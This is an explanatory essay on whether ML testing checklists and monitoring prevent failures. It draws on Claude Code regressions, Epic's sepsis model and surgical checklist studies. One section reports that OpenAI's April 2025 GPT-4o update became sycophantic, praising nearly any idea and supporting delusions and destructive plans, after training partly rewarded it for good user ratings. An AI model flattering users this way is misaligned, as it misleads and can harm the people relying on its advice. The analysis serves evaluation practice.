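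On March 4, Anthropic lowered how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much faster responses on most tasks. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. The tests had detected the loss in quality, but they couldn't determine whether faster responses were worth it to users, and the company underestimated how much the loss mattered to them.

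The second change, on March 26, was supposed to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, leaving less text to reprocess. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

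The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and internal use at Anthropic. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026) disputes this in a comment also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user isn't representative, but his account is a good reason to treat resumed sessions as an important slice. Staff who mostly start fresh sessions to try out a feature would rarely see the fault.

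A check on cost might also have exposed it. The program stores recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but deleting reasoning on every turn kept making the stored copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A change designed to make resumed sessions cheaper was therefore probably making them more expensive. The ML test score calls for tracking computing performance by code version, and a graph of the cost of resumed sessions could have shown the increase without anyone having to judge the quality of answers.

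The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction to the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

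This is close to the old test of leaving out one feature at a time, applied to a prompt. It worked, but Anthropic ran it only after the release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations for each model on every change to this prompt. More evaluations will produce more drops by chance, but the same drop on two models, as happened here, is better evidence than a drop on one.

Anthropic's checks missed all three problems, but they let the company confirm immediately that the model and its servers were working normally. That ruled out the kind of fault it had in 2025 and narrowed the search to the product.

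### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

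OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause as the company understood it a few days later. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Sculley and colleagues had described the same problem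 in simpler models, where changing one input alters the weight of all the others.

The first premise held, because OpenAI knew about this kind of failure. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who pointed out that its published rules for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time but hadn't fully anticipated how much harm it could do. OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

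The second premise failed because none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't turned them into release tests. A test could present the model with the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

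The tests it did run mostly gave good results, and the A/B experiment was misleading. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. But the training had partly rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so the experiment confirmed that the training had worked without showing whether the answers were good for people.

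The ML test score would not have corrected this. It includes a check that offline metrics track live ones, and here the two agreed. The check assumes that the live metric, such as engagement or user happiness, is what the company should want. A larger experiment wouldn't have helped either, since it would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, which was a failure of the fifth premise. The testers were worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy, so the warning was less obvious then than it looks in hindsight. A company that stopped every release somebody found slightly odd might release very little. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over this kind of judgement even when the numbers look good.

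### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

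The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. In a group of 1,000 patients, about 70 would have sepsis. The model would flag roughly 180 patients, including about 22 of the 70 with sepsis, and would miss the other 48, about two-thirds of the cases. Doctors would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

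Epic measured the wrong thing when it tested its model, although it used plenty of data: 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

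The original model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's risk score could then rise, correctly predicting something the doctor already knew. The Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, and used a definition of sepsis closer to that of American health authorities. Singh attributes the gap to these different definitions and doesn't accuse Epic of a calculation error.

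A check on live quality that used Epic's definitions would probably have kept reporting good results. The sepsis model didn't crash or become stale, and no input changed units. Of the ML test score's 28 tests, the comparison of offline and live metrics comes closest to addressing the problem, because it would have led somebody to ask whether patients were getting treatment sooner. But the suggested method, serving a deliberately worse model to some users, would be hard to justify with sepsis patients. The list also has no test for label leakage, a problem closely related to using antibiotics as an input.

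The model's accuracy in other validations differed from the Michigan result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could therefore learn little about the model's accuracy on its own patients from a test done elsewhere, including Epic's.

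In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. They ran the old version in the background on the same patients, as in a shadow test. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

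It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The study couldn't show whether the new version saves lives.

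By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, even though its failure had been published and a better model had been released.

### Missing checks, weak checks and wrong measures

The four cases contain eight separate faults. For each fault, the table lists the tests that come closest to covering it and the main reason the checks in use didn't prevent it. Times run from release to the first fix or rollback, except for Epic, where the time runs to the published validation.

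| Fault | Time in use | Closest tests | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | 30 days | Model 6, Monitor 7 | Too insensitive |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | Monitor 7 | No specific check |
| Wrong choice of probable tokens | 9 to 17 days | Infra 2, Monitor 7 | Too insensitive |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 34 days | Model 2 | Measured the loss but undervalued it |
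| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 15 days | Model 6, Infra 3, Monitor 6 | Too insensitive |
| Word limits in Claude Code | 4 days | Data 2, Infra 4 | Too insensitive |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 5 days | Infra 4, Model 2 | No specific check, and a misleading live metric |
| Poor detection by Epic's model | About 3 years | Model 2, Monitor 7 | Wrong measure of success |

The first premise mostly holds. Misrouted traffic, wrong settings, lossy shortcuts, flattery and unreliable labels were all known problems before these systems failed. But it holds partly because these descriptions are broad enough to make almost any failure look familiar. "A bug in the code that manages sessions" is a known kind of failure, but nobody at Anthropic had predicted that a program would delete the model's reasoning on every turn after an hour's break.

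The second premise also depends on how broadly the list is worded. "Model quality is sufficient on important slices" covers the misrouted requests and the idle sessions, if the team thinks of those slices. An item that broad covers nearly everything, but a team can't tell from it where to look. A narrow check, such as Anthropic's new one for unexpected characters, would probably catch a repeat of the same fault at once but miss most others. A list with broad items can therefore satisfy the second premise, but the third becomes harder to satisfy.

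The third premise is the weakest in these cases. Four of the eight faults got past checks of roughly the right kind because the checks covered too few cases, or the wrong ones. The usual remedies (larger samples, more slices and evaluations on the live system) would not have helped with Epic's model, because a bigger test against the same billing codes would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. Somebody had to question the definition of success, and researchers at a customer's hospital, who had no part in building the model, did so.

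Adding an item after each failure is still worthwhile where no check existed. Testing for stray Thai characters, for example, takes little effort. But a list that grows only this way covers only failures that have already happened, and Anthropic's experience shows that the next one can soon come from a different part of the system.

### The failures that nobody reports

These cases were bound to make checks look bad, because companies publish postmortems about failures that reached their users, which the checks had missed. When a test stops a bad model, an engineer fixes it and nobody outside the company hears about it.

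Public failure reports can make tests look less effective than they are, because they leave out the harmful changes that tests stopped. Suppose a company makes 100 harmful changes in a year and its tests stop 95. The other five reach customers, and each leads to a public report explaining how the change passed every test. The reports would look the same if the company had made only five harmful changes and its tests had stopped none.

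Some evidence does cover problems that tests and monitors caught. Breck and colleagues say that canary releases catch many problems at Google, including models that a server can't run and unstable calculations, though they give no count. Microsoft's incident database is less selective than a set of postmortems because it includes problems that monitors found. Monitors detected 61.7% of the generative-AI incidents in the database and 86.3% of those in other services. These figures leave out some successes because, according to Chen and colleagues, Microsoft's automatic tools resolve some problems before customers notice them. The figures also exclude any faults that the company's tests stopped before release.

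Selection also works in the other direction, because failures that neither the checks nor the users notice go unreported. Epic's model was in use for about three years before the Michigan study appeared, and most hospitals don't have a research team that could have done such a study. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to millions of people within days, but a model that gave slightly worse advice to one small group might never attract attention. Companies also choose which failures to explain in public, and they write the explanations themselves.

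The four cases can therefore show that a checklist doesn't catch every failure that matters, since one clear exception is enough, but they can't show what share it catches. To estimate that share, a company would have to count the bad changes its checks stopped as well as those that got through. It could also insert known faults, such as amounts in cents or requests sent to the wrong server, into a test copy of its system and record which checks fire.

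Anthropic reran its automatic code reviewer on the code that had deleted Claude's reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on the newer Opus 4.7 model but not on Opus 4.6. Repeating this test on a few hundred old faults instead of one, including faults that the original checks had caught, would give a much better estimate of how reliable the checks are.

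## Whether using a checklist reduces failures

The fourth and fifth premises were that teams carry out checks properly, not just on paper, and that somebody acts on the results. If either is false, even a sensitive check prevents nothing. Several groups of researchers have asked practitioners how they work, which gives some evidence on both premises. There seems to be no study that compares failures in ML teams with and without a checklist, so the best evidence on whether checklists reduce harm comes from surgery.

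### Who monitors, and how

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. In their own survey of 91 practitioners, 77% said they monitored their systems. Both results can be true, because the second figure counts practitioners rather than models, and an engineer who monitors one model out of five would answer yes.

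The 77% also includes some weak forms of monitoring. Of all respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% checked by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these methods. On the ML test score, a manual check earns at most half a point, and relying on user feedback earns nothing.

About 70% of respondents had run into problems in live systems, most often with the quality of a model's outputs. About 40% needed at least three days to find and fix a problem. At the card company, a delay that long would mean declining grocery purchases for three days or more.

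Calculated from the published percentages, about 75% of respondents who monitored their systems had met a problem, compared with 48% of those who didn't. Monitoring reveals faults that other teams never notice, and a team that has had a bad failure has good reason to start monitoring, so monitoring is unlikely to have caused the extra problems. A manager therefore can't judge a new monitor by counting reported incidents, because a good monitor may raise the count.

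These percentages are rough. The researchers found most of their respondents through LinkedIn and paid the other 28 through a recruitment site. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may not apply to large companies.

### Guesswork and ignored alerts

Interviews give a better idea of why checks fail. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers from different companies, who had each been responsible for a live model, for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). One engineer had no idea how well the models performed on live data, because feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came.

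Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. This is much better than labelling none, but it detects only large changes. By the sample-size formula used earlier for language models, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 200 new labels, or ten days' work, even if the company already has about 200 labels from before the fall.

The ML test score requires a team to know how quickly its model loses quality with age. None of the 18 engineers described a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. One called the schedule "finger to the wind". At another company, retraining took three to four hours, so the team started each run as soon as the last one finished. When retraining takes few resources, doing it often is a sensible way to avoid the question, and one engineer's team retrained daily for that reason. But frequent retraining also gets bad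 data into the model sooner.

Engineers often put an alert on every feature and every prediction, and then had too many to investigate. One engineer ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one alert in years that was worth getting up for at night. At another company, new engineers panicked during their first two shifts on call, so new hires now shadow a colleague first. That company was also building a model to predict, from engineers' past reactions, which alerts were worth showing. Such a model would reduce the number of unhelpful alerts, but it would also learn to hide a useful alert if engineers had wrongly ignored it for a year.

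Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. Experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves, because they knew the system's usual patterns. But this knowledge is lost when they leave. Five of the 18 said that staff turnover made data checks hard to sustain, since whoever took over a set of limits might not understand why a colleague had chosen them.

Teams also sometimes act on a problem without repairing its cause. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. An engineer added a rule for that one name, because relabelling the training data would have taken far more work. Such rules pile up, and engineers become afraid to remove them in case something else breaks.

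The interviews also include a case where code review, one of the 28 tests, caught a mistake. An engineer changed the training code and accidentally swapped two variables. Training accuracy was still high, so no automatic check would have raised an alarm. A colleague happened to notice the swap during the review, and the engineer who described it thought nothing else would have caught it.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The researchers rated the monitoring in four groups as "early", a category for teams that mainly work by hand and rarely act on what they track, and in only one group as "advanced".

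People in six of the seven groups tracked their models' predictions, but only two groups had written rules for which feature values were valid, a practice close to the first test on Google's list. One of those two still ran for a few months with a filter that wrongly removed a quarter of its data. A participant in that group said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because colleagues reported odd outputs.

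The advanced group had a problem much like the switch from dollars to cents. Somebody changed a setting in the program that imported source data, and the model began raising more false alarms. Finding the cause took "a pretty busy two weeks". The group's systems recorded every version of every setting, but nobody had connected those records to the alerts. The group had also partly solved the problem of false alarms by acting only when several measures moved together, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions.

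These accounts make the fifth premise look weaker than the fourth. Most people in these studies had some checks, as did most of the 36 teams that Google interviewed, but many had more alerts than they could investigate or no quick way to trace one to its cause. The evidence is limited because people described their own work and the researchers didn't compare their accounts with dashboards or incident records. Nobody counted how many failures the ignored alerts could have prevented.

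### How researchers have evaluated monitoring tools

There is little evidence that monitoring prevents harm, even when a team reads its alerts. In the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 of the 78 sources on monitoring approaches and tools had no formal evaluation, and only nine had been evaluated in live production.

Of the 45 sources with no evaluation, 42 come from outside academic journals and conferences, especially from the websites of monitoring tools. Among sources that present an approach or tool, eight of the 24 academic ones evaluated it in live production, compared with one of the 54 others. One supplier reports use by more than 4,000 teams and another reports monitoring over 10 billion predictions, but neither figure is evidence that a customer had fewer failures.

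Even the formal evaluations mostly measure whether a tool detects faults and how fast it runs, and rarely its effect on staff or business results. For the cents fault, a monitor has to fire, somebody has to read the alert and trace it to the payments database, and the company has to stop the wrong declines before they affect many customers. A study of how often the monitor fires tests only the first step. Software usually handles detection and alerting, while people do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alerts, so the least-studied steps are those that depend most on people.

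Naveed and colleagues divide the whole system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the control of agents, the servers, and the business process that uses the output. No source in the review covers all five, but only systems with AI agents have the third layer. Complete monitoring of the card company's fraud model would therefore cover four layers, and eight sources cover four. Most cover fewer, and a team that monitors only the model may see its predictions change without being able to find out why.

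A lack of evaluation isn't evidence that a tool fails. Nobody needs a trial to justify a rule that rejects negative payment amounts. But a company about to spend heavily on a monitoring platform, or to require every team to use one, could reasonably expect better evidence than how many customers the platform has.

### What happened when hospitals adopted a checklist

Researchers have measured how surgical checklists affect deaths and complications, which hospitals record with or without a checklist. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour, and whether anyone has counted the sponges.

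*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals adopted it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical checklist. In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring public reports on its use. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

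| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, nearly all in the province |
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Same-day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Introduction | Local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting, with no required team training |
| Measure of use | Six safety steps, recorded for each patient | Hospitals' own reports |
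| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The observed fall, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations. Reliably detecting a fall that small would take roughly 295,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as the study had. But the study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths like the one in the 2009 study.

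### Why the two studies may disagree

Both studies compared patients before and after the change, without a control group. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year so that a general improvement in surgery was unlikely to explain the result. They couldn't rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know somebody is studying them. The improvement was at least as large without a researcher in the operating room, but the surgical teams still knew about the study.

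The patients were different too. Most of the operations in Ontario were same-day procedures, and about a fifth were on the eye, so fewer patients were at risk. The gains in the 2009 study were larger in poorer countries. In its four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in complications was statistically significant, but the fall in the death rate, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not.

The results from individual hospitals also leave it unclear how the checklist worked. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got every step they needed rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. In one hospital the share rose only from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. In another the share fell slightly, and complications still fell from 7.5% to 5.5%.

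The six steps can't explain those two improvements. The checklist also required teams to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did this. Chance and the Hawthorne effect are the other possible explanations. If the improvements came from the discussion, a hospital that ticks the boxes without having it would lose most of the benefit.

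Much of the argument over Ontario is about whether its hospitals actually used the surgical checklist. From mid-2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial in which Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health questioned those figures. A reply published by Longwoods came from people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew the programme well but also had a stake in its success. They objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, and worried that its publication might harm patients.

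Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the list may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a fully completed list and 57% higher for those with none.

Urgency probably explains much of that result, so it is weaker evidence for using the list properly than it looks. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* notes that the Dutch staff completed the list less often in urgent operations and for sicker patients. Such patients are more likely to die anyway. In Ontario, before the checklist was introduced, the risk of death was 4.5% in emergency operations and 0.7% overall.

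Results from individual hospitals in Ontario also show how selective reporting could mislead. After adopting a checklist, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. If those six had published their results and the other 95 had not, the checklist would have looked very effective. Case studies of ML monitoring could mislead in the same way, because companies are more likely to write them when a tool has worked.

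Reviews of the research have not settled the question. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 review of several meta-analyses, reports that they agree that rates of death and complications are lower after hospitals adopt the surgical checklist, but it rates confidence in them as critically low, partly because most of the underlying studies were observational. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, all before-and-after comparisons or cohort studies. *Implementation of surgical debriefing programs in large health systems* describes later results as less promising than the first and finds little evidence that compulsory use helped large health systems.

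Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had tested the surgical checklist in a randomised trial. Haugen and colleagues published one from two Norwegian hospitals the following year. Complications fell after the hospitals began using the list, but deaths across the two hospitals did not fall significantly. A moderate benefit when staff use the list well seems more likely than no effect or the halving of deaths reported in 2009.

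### How far the surgical results apply to ML teams

A surgical team goes through its checklist aloud just before a step that is hard to undo. A short list that ML engineers go through together before each release, such as Pandey's six gates, is closer to this than the ML test score, which a team might fill in once a quarter when no release is imminent.

Some items on the surgical checklist also have better evidence behind them. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut wound infections by between 33% and 88%. The checklist raised the share of patients who got them on time from 56% to 83%, which was a good reason to expect fewer infections. No comparable figure exists for most of the 28 tests, so a team that raises its score doesn't know how many fewer failures to expect.

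Ontario's experience is most relevant to a company that makes a checklist compulsory and publishes the results. Hospitals there had to report the percentage of operations in which they used the checklist, and it soon reached 98%. If a company ranks its departments by test score, the scores may rise just as quickly, and the company would need some other way to find out whether teams had changed how they work.

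### Engineering practices and their reported effects

Studies of ML teams have relied on practitioners' impressions of the results. "Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning", a 2020 paper by Serban and colleagues, lists 29 practices, such as peer review of training scripts. The researchers asked 313 practitioners which practices their teams followed and what effects they saw. Statistical models could use a team's practices to predict the reported effects, including software quality and how well the team could trace its results.

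This evidence can help decide which practices to study further, but the same person reported both the practices and their effects. An engineer who is proud of the team may give high ratings to both. Teams with more money or experience may also adopt more practices and build better software for other reasons. Booking.com's results have similar weaknesses.

Research on fairness checklists has looked more closely at how people would use them. Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners for "Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI" (2020). They found that a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who push for fairness. For example, an engineer who wants two more weeks to test a speech system on different accents has a better case if the company's checklist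 requires the test.

They also warned that teams may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs, and that its effect depends on the company's culture. The speech team in Google's interviews, which was sure its system couldn't be biased, is an example of the risk. Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners wanted from a checklist and what worried them about it, but didn't measure whether the resulting systems treated people more fairly.

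### The case for checklists and the case against

A checklist can be worth using even if it prevents few failures. Suppose the card company expects one serious data fault every two years, and each costs $300,000 in lost fees and angry customers. The expected loss is $150,000 a year. If the checks cost $45,000 a year, including the time spent on alerts, they break even by preventing 30% of that loss. This is realistic because many failures, such as the switch to cents, are easy to catch.

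Evidence from medicine outside surgery offers some support for this optimism. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes an earlier checklist programme, led by Pronovost, to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The checklist covered a single procedure with a few well-understood steps. A machine-learning team could copy that by starting with a few checks for faults it has already had, instead of all 28 tests.

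The $45,000 is wasted if nobody reads the alerts, and the interviews suggest that they often go unread. A completed checklist can also make a company overconfident. A manager who sees full marks may release a model sooner, or move the engineer who used to look through odd predictions to other work. The company might then have more failures than before, even as its checklist scores improve. In Ontario, hospitals reported using a surgical checklist in 98% of operations, but the death rate did not fall significantly.

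Supporters reply that this is an argument against using a list badly. They are partly right, since a hospital can't expect much from a list that staff don't read aloud. But if they blame every disappointing result on poor use, no result could count against checklists. And if a list works only with training, a committed local leader and visits from experts, a company has to include their cost and shouldn't expect the same benefit from just sending its teams a form.

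A fairer test would define proper use of the checklist in advance and measure it independently. Once a quarter, the card company could switch the amounts to cents in a test copy of its system, send the resulting alerts to the engineers on call, and time how long they take to find the cause. If nobody responds for three days, the company has learned that its alerts don't work, even if they passed the checklist. The drill takes a few hours and doesn't involve live customers.

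A large company could test whether checklists reduce failures by introducing one in randomly chosen teams first and in the rest a year later. If its ML systems averaged two serious incidents each per year and the checklist cut that by a quarter, the company would need about 110 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if incidents were concentrated in a few systems. Booking.com, which runs hundreds of ML systems, might have enough. Because better monitoring reveals more incidents, the company would also have to look for them in the same way in both groups, for instance by having outside reviewers examine a random sample of each system's decisions.
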